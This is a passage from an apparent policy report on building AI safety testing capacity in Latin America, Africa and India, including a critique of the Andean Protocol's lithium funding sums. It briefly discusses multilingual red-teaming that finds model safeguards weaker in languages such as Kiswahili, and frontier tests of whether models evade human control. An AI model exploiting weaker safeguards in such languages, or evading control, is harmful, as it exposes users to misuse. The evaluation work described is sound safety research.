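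Galdon Clavell and Magaard criticise the safety institutes for concentrating on frontier models, but they wrongly call the International AI Safety Report, which deals mainly with frontier risks, the first report by the International Network. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, which independent experts write with advice from an international panel. The interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024, six months before the network first met. Britain's institute provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which may explain the confusion. The network's own multilingual exercise is a better guide to its interests. Its members tested models in languages other than English, though these were general-purpose models and not a ministry's scoring system.

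### Could outsiders do the same work?

Outsiders already do some of this testing. Eticas, for example, began in Barcelona. The multilingual exercise covered Telugu, a language of southern India, and Farsi, although neither India nor Iran belongs to the International Network. Participating institutes had speakers of both languages. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* also describes a multilingual challenge run in late 2024 by Singapore's media development authority and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit. People from the Asia-Pacific region tried to make AI models misbehave. Developers can hire speakers too, and at the 2026 New Delhi summit several promised more multilingual testing.

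The Canadian team's Cantonese tests show that testers need to know local law as well as the language. The team translated its prompts into the Cantonese of Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone breach the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The team advised future exercises to take local law into account from the start. An institute in Nairobi would know which Kenyan rules apply to a question about mobile payments, whereas a Kiswahili speaker in London would have to find out.

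Outsiders may also lose interest. A company has a commercial reason to fix its product in Japanese, but much less reason to fix it in Tigrinya. A foreign institute follows its own government's priorities, and British ministers have already removed bias from their institute's remit. At the UN's July dialogue, Orembo reports, Costa Rica's science minister said that concentrated AI infrastructure also concentrates the evidence about AI's risks.

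Local testers most need access to the systems and the records behind them. A foreign body can get this access when somebody powerful wants the audit, as Eticas did when an international funder backed its work on the child-welfare system. Without such backing, it may get no access. Amnesty International tried to audit an algorithm that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records across government databases. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Amnesty was refused access and published its method and its human rights findings instead.

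Being local helps testers ask the right questions, but ministries don't have to answer them. A national institute would be in a stronger position if the law let it demand records from ministries and publish its findings. Without those powers, it might do no better than Amnesty, or its reports might be buried like the child-welfare audit.

### Does language testing lead to influence over frontier decisions?

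The dangers that most concern frontier testers vary little from place to place, so Britain's findings on whether a model can hack, design pathogens or evade human control hold in Kenya too. A Kenyan institute that repeated Britain's tests would provide a useful second opinion, but it would probably find nothing that required testing in Kenya.

Local knowledge matters more when testing how people might misuse a model. The scientific panel gives the example of an East African scam that uses mobile money and local languages, which existing model safeguards may not be designed to catch. Kenyan testers would know how such scams work and what a convincing message looks like.

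Language testing affects frontier decisions most clearly when it examines model safeguards. A developer that releases a model with dangerous abilities relies on safeguards to keep the public from using those abilities. If the safeguards work in English but fail in Kiswahili, they are weaker than the developer believes, and this matters in every country where people can use the model. Evidence of such a failure could give the developer good reason to delay a release or strengthen the safeguards, and it would come from knowledge that Kenya has and most frontier laboratories lack.

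The prompts in the multilingual exercise dealt mainly with ordinary crime, privacy and copyright, so they don't show whether safeguards against biological or serious cyber misuse also weaken in Kiswahili. The models also produced more nonsense in Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi than in widely used languages, and a confused answer is less useful to a criminal. To make the case to a developer, an institute would have to test a current frontier model on severe risks, which requires access to the model, secure facilities and specialists in those risks as well as speakers of the language.

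Kenya could end up with a narrow job. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore chose the test settings, ran the models and drew the overall conclusions, while Kenya assessed answers in its own language. Singapore is also a small country, but it could use multilingual testing to lead an international project because it had engineers and testing tools as well as people who could read the answers. A country that supplies only translation and scoring is easier to replace, since another institute can hire speakers of its language. Orembo wants African institutions to write their own benchmarks and run independent tests, and suggests pooling scarce experts in an institute under the African Union.

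Local tests are also more useful when the published results name the models. Vij and colleagues refer to the two models only as Model A and Model B. That may make it easier for companies to cooperate, but a Kenyan hospital choosing between the two can't tell which was safer in Kiswahili. If Kenya's institute published named results, the health ministry would know which model to refuse until its developer fixed it.

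## What has been proposed for Latin America, and do the sums work?

The International Network's ten-language exercise covered neither Spanish nor Portuguese, the main languages of most of Latin America. The network has no member from the region to ask for them. Researchers and officials have proposed several ways to give Latin America its own testers, including a Brazilian research centre and a regional institute funded partly by lithium revenue.

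### What already exists

Brazil has gone furthest. On 20 August 2026 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva announced an AI package worth about 2.3 billion reais. It includes about 50 million reais over two years for a National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, according to TNOnline's *Governo lança plano de IA que inclui supercomputadores, nuvem brasileira e parceria*. That is about 2% of the package, or roughly 4 million euros a year at the exchange rate implied by RTP's *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 ME para desenvolver IA e supercomputador*.

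Most of the money will go to computing power. Brazil plans to spend a billion reais on a supercomputer that should start operating in late 2027, and about 1.2 billion over five years on a computing centre in Rio de Janeiro. It will run the centre with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek.

The new centre in Minas Gerais is to analyse the risks and failures of AI models already on the market, following a European example, according to Exame's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,3 bilhões para infraestrutura de IA e supercomputador* (2026). The example is probably the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which has almost the same name. That centre's analysts support the European Commission, which can fine large online platforms, but Brazil's government says its own centre will have no authority over large platforms and will begin by studying good practice and the spread of AI. If the Brazilian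 centre showed that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Portuguese, the company would be free to ignore the finding.

A separate law could supply the missing power. In December 2024 Brazil's Senate passed a bill to create a national AI authority that could audit and punish companies, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* (2025), prepared by the Brazilian research organisation ITS Rio with the foreign policy think tank CEBRI, proposes an advisory institute to work alongside such an authority. The institute would adapt other countries' test methods and connect Brazilian bodies that already work on AI, such as Inmetro, the national measurement and standards agency. Neither the government nor companies would control it alone, which the two organisations hope would make companies more willing to share information.

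Microsoft paid for part of the report, which recommends an institute with no power over companies like Microsoft. Readers may want to bear that funding in mind, although the British and American institutes have no such power either.

The region's governments have also signed a series of declarations. Ministers met in Santiago in 2023 and Montevideo in 2024 to discuss AI ethics, and 17 countries adopted a separate declaration on responsible AI in Cartagena. At a third ministerial summit, in Santo Domingo in June 2026, more than 20 countries agreed a roadmap for 2026 and 2027. SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) reports that the roadmap covers regulation, work, vulnerable groups, the environment and infrastructure. Governments will set up a group of specialists in disinformation, write a playbook for disinformation incidents, and make an existing working group permanent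 to track progress.

None of the actions that SciDev.Net lists involves testing a frontier model. Levy Daniel (2025) had already pointed out in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* that the Montevideo roadmap left out AI safety. She also noted that ministers had planned to meet every year. They skipped 2025, and in Santo Domingo they promised annual meetings again.

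The region has few people to staff an institute. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, a group of a couple of hundred people around the University of Buenos Aires, runs courses and publishes research, but much of this work comes out of short hackathons and depends on volunteers. In Brazil, researchers at the Federal University of Goiás built MiJaBench, a test in English and Portuguese. They found that whether a model refuses a hateful request can depend heavily on which minority the request targets. Developers could act on this finding. However, two of the region's best-known AI safety training programmes, one Brazilian and one in Mexico City, have closed.

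Latam-GPT is the best evidence that countries in the region can build something together. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, launched the language model, which is trained on text from the region, in Santiago in February 2026. More than 200 people in 15 countries worked on it. CENIA contributed 550,000 dollars, CAF, a regional development bank, added more, and the team trained the model on a supercomputer in northern Chile that cost 5 to 10 million dollars. It uses the architecture of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. *The Andean Protocol*, a June 2026 paper from AIEONME, gives these figures and treats Latam-GPT as proof that the region could afford a safety institute too.

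### The Andean Protocol

AIEONME is a small foundation in Jujuy, a lithium-mining province in northern Argentina. One author wrote the paper, and the foundation published it without outside funding. The paper has no official status and mentions no government that has agreed to take part. But it is the most detailed plan for a Latin American institute, and it includes enough numbers to check.

AIEONME argues that Latin America supplies lithium for the AI industry but has no seat in the bodies that evaluate frontier models. A regional institute would use some of the lithium revenue to win that seat. It would test whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, how they behave when acting autonomously, and how well they persuade people. It would also test safeguards in Spanish, Portuguese and Indigenous languages, which AIEONME calls a contribution that no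 English-speaking country's institute can make. This claim is more convincing for Quechua or Guaraní than for Spanish, because the European Union, whose members include Spain and Portugal, already belongs to the International Network.

The work would be split between existing organisations. CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for the region, would provide the secretariat in Santiago. CENIA would run the tests and CAF would hold the money. A centre in Petrópolis, Brazil, would handle tests in Portuguese and on biology and medicine, while another in Jujuy would specialise in Indigenous languages. The institute would grow in stages:

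| Period | Main steps | Staff | Budget per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 to February 2027 | Governments sign up and CAF sets aside 15 million dollars | None yet | None yet |
| March 2027 to December 2028 | The institute opens and runs its first tests | About 30, rising to more than 50 | 15–25 million dollars |
| 2029 to 2032 | It becomes a full regional institute | More than 150 by the end | 40–60 million dollars |
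| From 2033 | Member states turn it into a treaty organisation | Not given | Not given |

The budget assumes that testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. If companies refuse access to their models, the institute would start by testing open-weight models.

Some of the targets are inconsistent. The founding agreement names five countries, but the target for February 2027 is at least seven. The institute is supposed to seek membership of the International Network by the end of 2026, before it opens, but another list sets the deadline for joining at the end of 2028. These slips are small and would be easy to correct in a negotiation, but no negotiation has shaped the plan so far.

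### Can lithium pay for it?

Chile is meant to be the main funder. Codelco, its state-owned copper company, and SQM, a private lithium producer, have formed a joint venture to mine lithium until 2060. AIEONME estimates that the Chilean state will receive 25 to 45 billion dollars from the venture over its lifetime. It claims that roughly 0.2% of this revenue would fund the full institute, which would cost 40 to 60 million dollars a year.

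A 0.2% share of Chile's revenue from the venture would fall far short of the budget. Spread evenly over about 35 years, the revenue is 0.7 to 1.3 billion dollars a year, and 0.2% of that is 1.4 to 2.6 million. Chile would have to give up about 3 to 8% of the revenue to cover the whole budget. The paper's funding table puts Chile's contribution at only 20 million dollars a year, still to come from the 0.2% share, but even that would require 1.6 to 2.8% of the revenue.

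The author may have mistaken 0.2% of the lifetime total, which comes to 50 to 90 million dollars, for a yearly income. That money would fund the institute for a year or two. AIEONME states that it checks every claim against primary sources before publication, but accurate sources don't rule out errors in calculation.

A more optimistic forecast for lithium prices wouldn't make the claim true. Prices are volatile, and the paper reports a rise from about 13,400 dollars a tonne in December 2025 to 26,300 by late January 2026. At the higher price, selling 300,000 tonnes a year, the top of the venture's target range, would bring in about 7.9 billion dollars. Even if the state kept all of that and paid none of the mining costs, 0.2% of it would be less than 16 million dollars a year.

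Chile could decide to give 3% or more. But a finance minister could add a 0.2% levy to a budget with little argument, whereas an 8% levy would openly compete with schools and hospitals for money, and much of the benefit would go to other countries.

The Argentine contribution has a similar problem. Under the plan, the provinces of Jujuy, Salta and Catamarca would contribute 5 to 8 million dollars a year through a "1% royalty pool" and public stakes in new projects. But the three provinces together earned roughly 50 million dollars from lithium in 2025, and 1% of that is about half a million dollars.

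The author may instead mean one percentage point of the lithium's value at the mine. Argentina exported about $905 million of lithium in 2025, so one point would raise at most $9 million, which is enough. But national law caps provincial royalties at 3% of the value at the mine, so the provinces would give up a third of the most they can charge.

#### What if Chile pays nothing?

On paper, the institute could do without Chile's lithium contribution, because the other contributions in the plan add up to 40 to 56 million dollars a year, almost the whole budget.

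| Contributor | Planned amount per year (millions of dollars) | Intended source |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 15 | A share of the national AI plan |
| Three Argentine provinces | 5–8 | Lithium royalties and public stakes in projects |
| Colombia, Mexico, Uruguay and Costa Rica | 5–8 | Government contributions |
| CAF and the Inter-American Development Bank | 10–15 | Development finance |
| European Union and Britain | 5–10 | Grants |
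| Total | 40–56 | |

These are all targets, and AIEONME reports no pledge to meet any of them. Brazil's target of 15 million is roughly three times what its government has set aside each year for its own centre in Minas Gerais. The proposal needs Brazil's money from 2029, but RTP reports that the country's national AI plan, worth 23 billion reais in all, runs from 2024 to 2028. A later government would have to put the contribution into a new plan.

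CAF is the most credible contributor, because it helped pay for Latam-GPT and supported the Santo Domingo summit. Under the plan, the development banks, the EU and Britain would together provide 15 to 25 million dollars a year, which matches the institute's budget for its first two years. A small institute could therefore open without waiting for money from any national government in the region. But it would then depend largely on outside funders, including a bank whose largest shareholder is the United States, which fits poorly with the aim of giving Latin America its own voice.

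AIEONME also hopes to earn money by checking, in Spanish and Portuguese, whether AI companies comply with the EU's AI Act. This might bring in some income, but the companies would be paying the institute that assesses them, a conflict of interest that government institutes normally avoid.

Latam-GPT also doesn't show that the region can fund the institute. By the paper's estimate, the region built Latam-GPT for less than 15 million dollars in capital spending. The full institute would need at least two and a half times that amount every year, mostly to keep specialists whom companies and foreign institutes also want to hire. A government that will help pay once for a supercomputer it can publicly unveil may not pay salaries for ten years.

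### Cheaper ways to cooperate

Levy Daniel, a researcher at the University of San Andrés in Argentina, makes a more cautious case for regional cooperation. She wants governments to use the ministerial summits to agree on what AI safety means for them and to join international work on testing. She mentions two risks that an outsider might rank lower: misleading answers in Spanish, and companies' use of personal data from countries with weaker privacy laws than Europe's. She thinks support for regional institutes could be valuable because individual countries in the region lack the resources of richer ones, but she doesn't propose a budget or a design.

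*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a 2026 research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute, asked experts which kinds of cooperation were feasible. They ranked training, incident reporting and shared categories of risk highest, and sharing computing power and the details of advanced models lowest. The Andean Protocol depends on the two lowest-ranked kinds, since it needs a shared computing cluster and, eventually, access to companies' unreleased models.

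Suppose a Bogotá bank's chatbot gives a customer's account details to a fraudster. Under shared reporting, the bank would report the failure using a category that several countries have agreed on. If banks in Lima and Montevideo reported the same failure under that category, officials could see that the fault may lie in the model all three banks use, instead of each country seeing only one bank's mistake. The officials could then take the evidence to the model's developer together.

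Incident reporting is a way to supply evidence that changes what a developer does, and it needs far fewer specialists than a laboratory. But banks and hospitals have reasons to hide their failures, so governments would probably have to make reporting compulsory. Reports also come after the harm, which is too late for the most severe risks, so the region would still need its own institute or a foreign one to test models for those.

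Only seventeen people answered the Geneva study's general survey, and its percentages for Latin America fit a group of nine, so they reflect the views of a few informed people. Seven of the nine saw the lack of a regional framework as a constraint, and five rated the chance of meaningful agreement on AI standards within two to three years at 2 out of 5. When asked who should lead, they split almost evenly between CEPAL and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, but AIEONME treats the choice of CEPAL as settled.

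One of Ebner and colleagues' interviewees saw an advantage in having no strong regional framework, because it leaves countries flexible. That flexibility may be useful for regulation, where Brazil and Argentina want different things, but it is less useful for testing, because three small teams that each write their own Spanish-language safety test will mostly duplicate one another's work.

### Would governments agree?

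Argentina is the obvious obstacle. Levy Daniel contrasts Brazil, which favours regulating AI, with President Javier Milei's government, which wants little regulation so that Argentina can attract investors and become an AI hub. AIEONME expects no leadership from Milei and plans to recruit provinces instead. Argentina's constitution lets provinces make international agreements only if these don't conflict with national foreign policy. The plan would also seek funding from CAF, a bank partly owned by Argentina, to work around Argentina's national government.

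It may work better to propose an institute as a way to help local companies. A government can oppose regulation and still want an institute that only tests and advises. According to CEBRI, the founding director of South Korea's institute presented it as a body that helps Korean AI companies compete by reducing their risks. Argentina and Brazil have also cooperated on nuclear technology, which is more sensitive, through a joint inspectorate. Argentina's government might consider a proposal to test models in Spanish for the country's exporters, though it would not consider one for a "governance seat".

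Elections are harder to plan for. Levy Daniel warns that new governments in the region often drop what their predecessors agreed. Gabriel Boric attended the launch of Latam-GPT as Chile's president in February 2026, and the conservative José Antonio Kast replaced him the next month. Colombia, which hosted the Cartagena meeting, also elected a new president in 2026. Lula announced Brazil's package while campaigning for re-election.

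AIEONME would protect the institute by making it a programme of CEPAL with CAF as its treasurer, since both outlast governments. This would keep the institute in existence but wouldn't guarantee its income, because national and provincial governments are supposed to provide between two-thirds and three-quarters of the planned funding, and any of them could stop paying. The paper also describes the Cartagena Declaration as binding 17 countries, but Levy Daniel finds that the regional agreements have no means of enforcement.

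The plan also predicts that the United States and China will resist a Latin American institute with real authority, and it recommends a founding charter that favours neither. That balance will be hard to keep because the institute would need chips from the American company Nvidia and, later, access to American companies' models. Meanwhile Brazil, its second-largest national contributor, is building a computing centre with Huawei, a company under American trade restrictions. The American government might object to unreleased American models running near that centre.

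Brazil and Chile could start smaller, by writing one safety test in Spanish and Portuguese, running it on open-weight models and publishing the results with each model named. This would not require a treaty or lithium revenue, and other governments could use the results to judge whether a permanent institute was worth paying for. TNOnline reports that Brazil's government is open to working with other Latin American countries at the Rio centre, and CENIA already has partners in 15 countries.

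## What has been proposed for Africa?

The main African proposals have no budgets, while the Andean Protocol has one that doesn't add up. But Africa has more to build on. Kenya belongs to the International Network, and the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, adopted a common AI strategy in July 2024. Since then, researchers and a former prime minister have proposed several bodies that would test AI or respond to its dangers across the continent.

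### A plan for an African institute

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., August 2025) sets out the fullest plan. Most of its 25 authors work at African universities and research organisations, including seven at the Global Center on AI Governance, which publishes from South Africa.

To find out what African countries were already doing, they used the centre's Global Index on Responsible AI. Its researchers had looked in 41 African countries for work on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI. They accepted three kinds of evidence: a government framework such as a policy, a government action, or work by organisations outside government. They found at least one kind in 11 countries (26.8%) and all three only in Kenya.

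A country could count among the 11 because of work by a university or charity, even if its government had done nothing. Kenya's government framework was a passage in its digital masterplan about what a future AI plan should ensure. The 26.8% figure therefore probably overstates how many governments had acted. It is also old, because the researchers stopped collecting data in November 2023, the month Britain opened the first safety institute. South Africa's draft AI policy framework, which has a section on safety, came out in 2024, too late to count.

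The authors propose five steps:

1. Base AI policy on human rights, especially those of the people most exposed to harm.
2. Set up an African AI Safety Institute.
3. Teach the public about AI, in schools and through online courses and campaigns.
4. Build an early warning system for AI-driven threats, with benchmarks (standard tests) for more than 25 African languages.
5. Hold an annual AU forum on AI safety and security.

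The institute would test AI models developed in Africa, study risks, help governments and regulators reduce them, and represent African priorities in international discussions. Putting African models first is odd, since the paper warns that African developers and users rely on models trained mainly on Western data. The institute would also evaluate frontier models once it had secured enough computing power.

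They don't estimate how much computing power it would need, but they note that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, which makes complex automated evaluations difficult. Testing takes much less computing power than training, however, so a shared university cluster might be enough to start testing open-weight models. Such a cluster may soon be available. Jonathan Shock, a co-author, announced in February 2026 that the University of Cape Town would share advanced chips and cloud computing with researchers at other African universities, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026).

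The early warning system would scan social media, messaging services and radio for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, then alert journalists, community groups and the authorities. The benchmarks would show how accurately and fairly the system worked in each language. Testers could use similar benchmarks on commercial models, whose coverage of African languages is poor. Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?* cites a 2025 study that found major models supported only 42 of roughly 2,000 African languages. Four of them (Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy) had consistent coverage.

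A system that monitors messages across a continent would also be useful to a government that wants to silence its critics. Segun and colleagues note that Nigeria's government asked Twitter for access that would let it delete posts, and that activists in Uganda fear what the police may do with facial recognition. Yet the plan doesn't settle who would run the system or who could see its alerts, and it would need to settle both before anyone built it.

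The AU Commission would lead the annual forum, which would have a mandate of at least ten years. The plan does not specify whether the institute would also belong to the AU. The forum would publish a yearly report on AI safety in Africa, draft model regulations and negotiate with technology companies for the whole continent. Companies might find it harder to ignore 55 governments asking for the same safeguards than one small country, provided the governments kept to a common position.

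### Three other designs

Three months earlier, *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) had suggested a quicker route through the Africa AI Council, an advisory body that Smart Africa was then setting up. Smart Africa is an alliance of about 40 African governments with companies and other partners. Two of the paper's three authors also worked on the later 25-author proposal.

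The council would first gather African experts into a temporary working group, which would agree on a common position and represent the council abroad. A permanent task force would follow. The authors argued that countries need a year or two to build national AI governance, while a regional team could start sooner and with fewer resources. As national units developed, the task force would gradually become a place for them to share methods. The authors also wrote that Africa was excluded from the International Network, although Kenya had joined it six months earlier.

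In July 2026, Orembo proposed that a regional institute operate through the AU and build on its AI strategy and data policy. She wants civil society groups involved because they often come across harms before they appear in any official record.

The most ambitious idea came from Lassina Zerbo, a former prime minister of Burkina Faso who had earlier run the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban. At a security forum in Lomé, Togo, in October 2025, he called for a single continental agency for AI. TechTrendsKE's *There Is Momentum for an African AI Authority* adds possible functions, including vetting high-risk uses of AI and emergency powers to coordinate the response to a cross-border attack. These details come from the journalist, and the forum did not produce a finished design.

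| Proposal | Who would govern it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| African AI Safety Institute | Left open | Test models, study risks and advise governments |
| Safety task force | The Africa AI Council | Check models in use against safety standards and support national units |
| Institute operating through the AU | The AU | Pool specialists to test imported systems in African conditions |
| Continental AI agency | Left open | Set standards, coordinate technical help and act when AI threatens security |

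None of the proposals names a funder or explains how the new body would make a company hand over a model or withdraw a dangerous one. Zerbo's agency would come closest to having authority of its own.

Smart Africa's board formally established the Africa AI Council in November 2025 to make recommendations, but none of the council's six working groups is dedicated to safety. Its 15 members are seven government ministers and eight others, including managers from Google, Microsoft and the telecoms company Orange, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). The working groups cover infrastructure, talent, data, markets, investment and governance, according to *Smart Africa Launches Africa AI Council to Drive Continental AI Strategy*. Safety could fit under governance, which includes regulation and standards.

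In March 2026 the council outlined a strategy centred on an AI investment fund. THD's *Afrique : un fonds de 2,5 milliards de dollars envisagé* reports plans to finance start-ups and training, and an estimate that Africa needs $9 billion of new data centres. The outlet's editor sits on the council, so he was well placed to know its priorities. A safety task force would compete with these plans for attention, and it would have to judge Google's and Microsoft's models for a council that includes both companies.

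The AU has put more effort into diplomacy and policy than into testing. In September 2026 its Commission brought African ambassadors together in Geneva to coordinate their position in AI negotiations, according to *Africa’s AI Push Needs Authority Limits for Autonomous Agents*, an opinion piece on iAfrica.com. A 2025 roadmap from the AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, proposes an advisory council on AI governance and an investment fund. Capital FM reports that the AU will review its AI strategy in 2027, which would be a natural time for governments to consider Orembo's institute.

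Zerbo's call has so far been followed by a new advisory body, the Africa Public Interest AI Council, which joined the Africa AI Council in October 2026. It will commission research and advise governments, but it will not regulate. The Standard's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* reports that the new council has six members, an initial term of two years and support from the Open Society Foundations, a private funder.

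### What has membership done for Kenya?

Kenya joined the International Network without a safety institute of its own. Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, represents Kenya, according to Segun and colleagues. Public accounts of Kenya's work in the network don't mention permanent staff, a budget or a written mandate.

Kenya's draft AI policy would create a Kenya AI Safety Institute (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Five-Year AI and Data Pact With Stanford's Hoover Institution*). Officials were still validating the draft in September 2026. Two senior officials in the ministry then have to approve it before the public can comment (The Standard, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*). Meanwhile, several offices share the work. Thigo answers to the president, the Communications Authority runs a scheme for supervising new AI products, and the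 Foreign Ministry signs agreements with AI companies.

There is no public evidence that membership has given Kenya access to unreleased models. Kenya's best-documented contribution to the network was scoring Kiswahili answers in the multilingual exercise, which didn't require such access because the models were open-weight. In February 2026, more than a year after Kenya joined, Thigo told a panel in New Delhi that African scientists needed access to models for evaluation and safety research. Digital Watch also reports his complaint that African governments have AI strategies but no AI policies, and that his public-sector colleagues think AI just means ChatGPT.

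Kenya may get further by dealing directly with a company. On 22 September 2026, it signed a declaration with Anthropic covering skills, public services, research, and AI safety and evaluation. KBC's *Kenya, Anthropic advance responsible AI collaboration* reports that the declaration should strengthen Kenya's capacity to take part in evaluating new technology. But *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the two sides announced no funding, computing power, testing tools or timetable.

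Network membership may have helped Kenya make contacts. KBC credits Elizabeth Kelly, among others. She headed the American safety institute when the network first met in San Francisco, and later joined Anthropic. That is only a possible connection, and the agreement is between Kenya and the company.

A few days before the signing, Anthropic said in a report on misuse of its models that it had removed an account one person had used to produce Kenyan political content at scale before the 2027 election. A safety institute in Nairobi could have tested in advance how easily the model would write such material, but it could not have found the account, because only the company can see what its users ask for. For this kind of misuse, Kenya needs companies to promise to warn its officials promptly, and it could negotiate that promise without any testers.

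Kenya's clearest influence on AI rules has come through diplomacy. In December 2025 it led the UN Environment Assembly to adopt a resolution on AI and the environment. The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* reports that Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates objected to parts of the text, and that negotiators removed its references to the water and energy that AI consumes. Without those references, the resolution is much less useful to a town with a data centre that uses a lot of water.

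Kenya is now working on a declaration on AI safety with Australia, Britain and other countries. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* says the talks focus particularly on protecting children. Australia and Britain also belong to the International Network, so Kenya's membership may have helped here too. But nothing public shows that a developer, a buyer or a foreign regulator has changed a decision because of evidence from Kenya. By that measure, membership has not yet given Kenya a real role in frontier AI governance.

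### One institute or many?

Orembo argues that Africa's 54 countries differ so much in institutions and infrastructure that most could not run a sophisticated testing body. Pooling specialists would also help with the shortage of them, because a dozen good testers can accomplish more in one team than scattered across twelve ministries. Thigo was blunter in New Delhi, where he told African countries to stop competing.

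The case for a single African institute is strongest for assessing model risk, because the findings apply everywhere and there is little reason for 54 countries to each repeat the work. The institute's testers could also speak to developers on behalf of many countries.

Deployment risk is harder for a continental body to handle, because auditors need a ministry's records and the AU has no general power to inspect them. Segun and colleagues acknowledge that even the AU's AI strategy depends on whether member states are willing and able to carry it out. A national unit with a few staff and a legal right to demand records might achieve more than a large institute in another country.

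Splitting the work would therefore make sense, with one regional team for frontier models and small national units for the systems each government uses. Wiaterek and colleagues propose something close to this, since their task force would help countries build their own units. But the regional team could hire away the few specialists those units need. Temporary postings, after which staff return to their governments, could reduce that risk.

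African countries can start national projects without waiting for a continental agreement or for the largest countries to act. On 27 October 2026 Eswatini, which has just over a million people, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre. Its national standards authority runs the centre with AICE Africa, which supplies the technical expertise. According to The Standard's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*, the centre will train regulators and auditors, publish a baseline report on African AI standards and try to bring African experience into international standards. Its testing laboratory is still a proposal. Doing standards work before building a laboratory is sensible for a small country, because commenting on draft standards does not require owning chips.

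A continental institute would also have to persuade companies that their models would be secure there. Segun and colleagues cite a 2020 report alleging that China spied on the AU's headquarters in Addis Ababa through the building's security cameras, which China denied. An American developer would probably raise this allegation before sending an unreleased model to an AU laboratory. Hosting the testers at a well-protected university, with the AU only on the governing board, might ease that concern.

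### Lessons from Africa's disease agency

In a 2026 submission to the UN, the African Observatory on Responsible AI wrote that AI governance initiatives often "start from ground zero, build up, run out of funds, and collapse". It considered a new continental body but concluded that strengthening and connecting existing ones would probably work better. At least four people who took part in its consultation had earlier co-written proposals for a new institute or task force. They may not agree with everything in the submission, but it shows that the case for a new body is not settled even among people who have proposed one.

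The closest African precedent for a shared AI institute is the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), which the African Union launched in January 2017 after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It has a headquarters in Ethiopia and regional centres in Egypt, Gabon, Kenya, Nigeria and Zambia. In August 2024 it declared the spread of mpox a continental emergency, a day before the World Health Organization declared a global one. This shows that a shared African body can gain the authority to make serious judgements without waiting for an institution elsewhere. An AI institute would start from a weaker position because it would depend on companies for access to closed models, while African laboratories can collect virus samples without a company's permission.

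Outsiders have paid for much of what the agency does. In 2021 the Mastercard Foundation committed $1.3 billion to a vaccination programme with Africa CDC, and China built the agency's headquarters. The AU has tried to reduce its reliance on foreign money. In 2016 its leaders agreed to fund the organisation through a 0.2% levy on imports, the same percentage that AIEONME proposes taking from Chile's lithium revenue. Years later, many member states still had not introduced the levy, and some worried that it would break international trade rules.

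African states also bargained collectively during the pandemic. In 2021 they used a joint purchasing trust to order 220 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, under a contract that few of them could have won alone. But regular deliveries began only in August, when many rich countries had already vaccinated most of their adults. A joint agreement with an AI developer could also leave them waiting unless it set a date for access to each new model.

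An AI safety institute would have fewer possible donors than a disease agency. AI companies have money to give, but the institute would be testing their products. Foreign governments might expect it to study the risks that worry them most. It would be safer for member states to pay the core staff, even if that meant starting with a handful of countries and ten employees, and for donors to fund only separate projects such as the language benchmarks.

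## What have India and its neighbours built?

India's government announced a national safety institute in January 2025. It has also paid for AI safety research and arranged cheap access to more than 45,000 advanced chips. But by October 2026 the institute still had no formal constitution.

### How the IndiaAI Safety Institute is meant to work

India's safety institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, the government's five-year programme for chips, models and training. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" design, in which a central office, the hub, distributes projects to universities, research bodies and companies. The hub could, for example, pay a university group to build a tool that detects deepfakes in Tamil.

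This design funds places that already have expertise. It is less suited to testing an unreleased model, because testers have only a few weeks. The developer also has to trust everyone who handles the model, so it might share the model with one secure team but not with a dozen campuses.

The institute has no statute of its own. IndiaAI, which runs the mission, is a division of a company that the electronics ministry set up, according to a job advertisement (Digital India Corporation, 2026). The company is a not-for-profit, according to an older advertisement, *DIC Recruitment 2024* (Digital India Corporation, 2023). This arrangement does not let the institute demand a model from a developer or records from a ministry.

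In February 2026 Prime Minister Narendra Modi said India had launched the institute a year earlier, according to EdexLive's *IndiaAI Safety Institute is dedicated mechanism for ethical, safe, and responsible deployment*. Three months later, the mission advertised for a director on a temporary contract. The advertisement, Digital India Corporation's *Director* (2026), lists duties that include finalising the institute's scope of work, recruiting its researchers and engineers, and overseeing tests of AI systems developed and deployed in India. On 7 October Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, still described formally constituting the institute as a future step, as Ayush reported in *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

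There is no public sign that the institute has hired a team. Rudra Chaudhuri, who works at an Indian policy initiative called the Global Innovation Square, complained on 1 October that AI models "will not wait for a hiring cycle". He argues in the Hindustan Times article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* that the government should treat the institute as seriously as it treated the Atomic Energy Commission in 1948.

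### A very small share of the money

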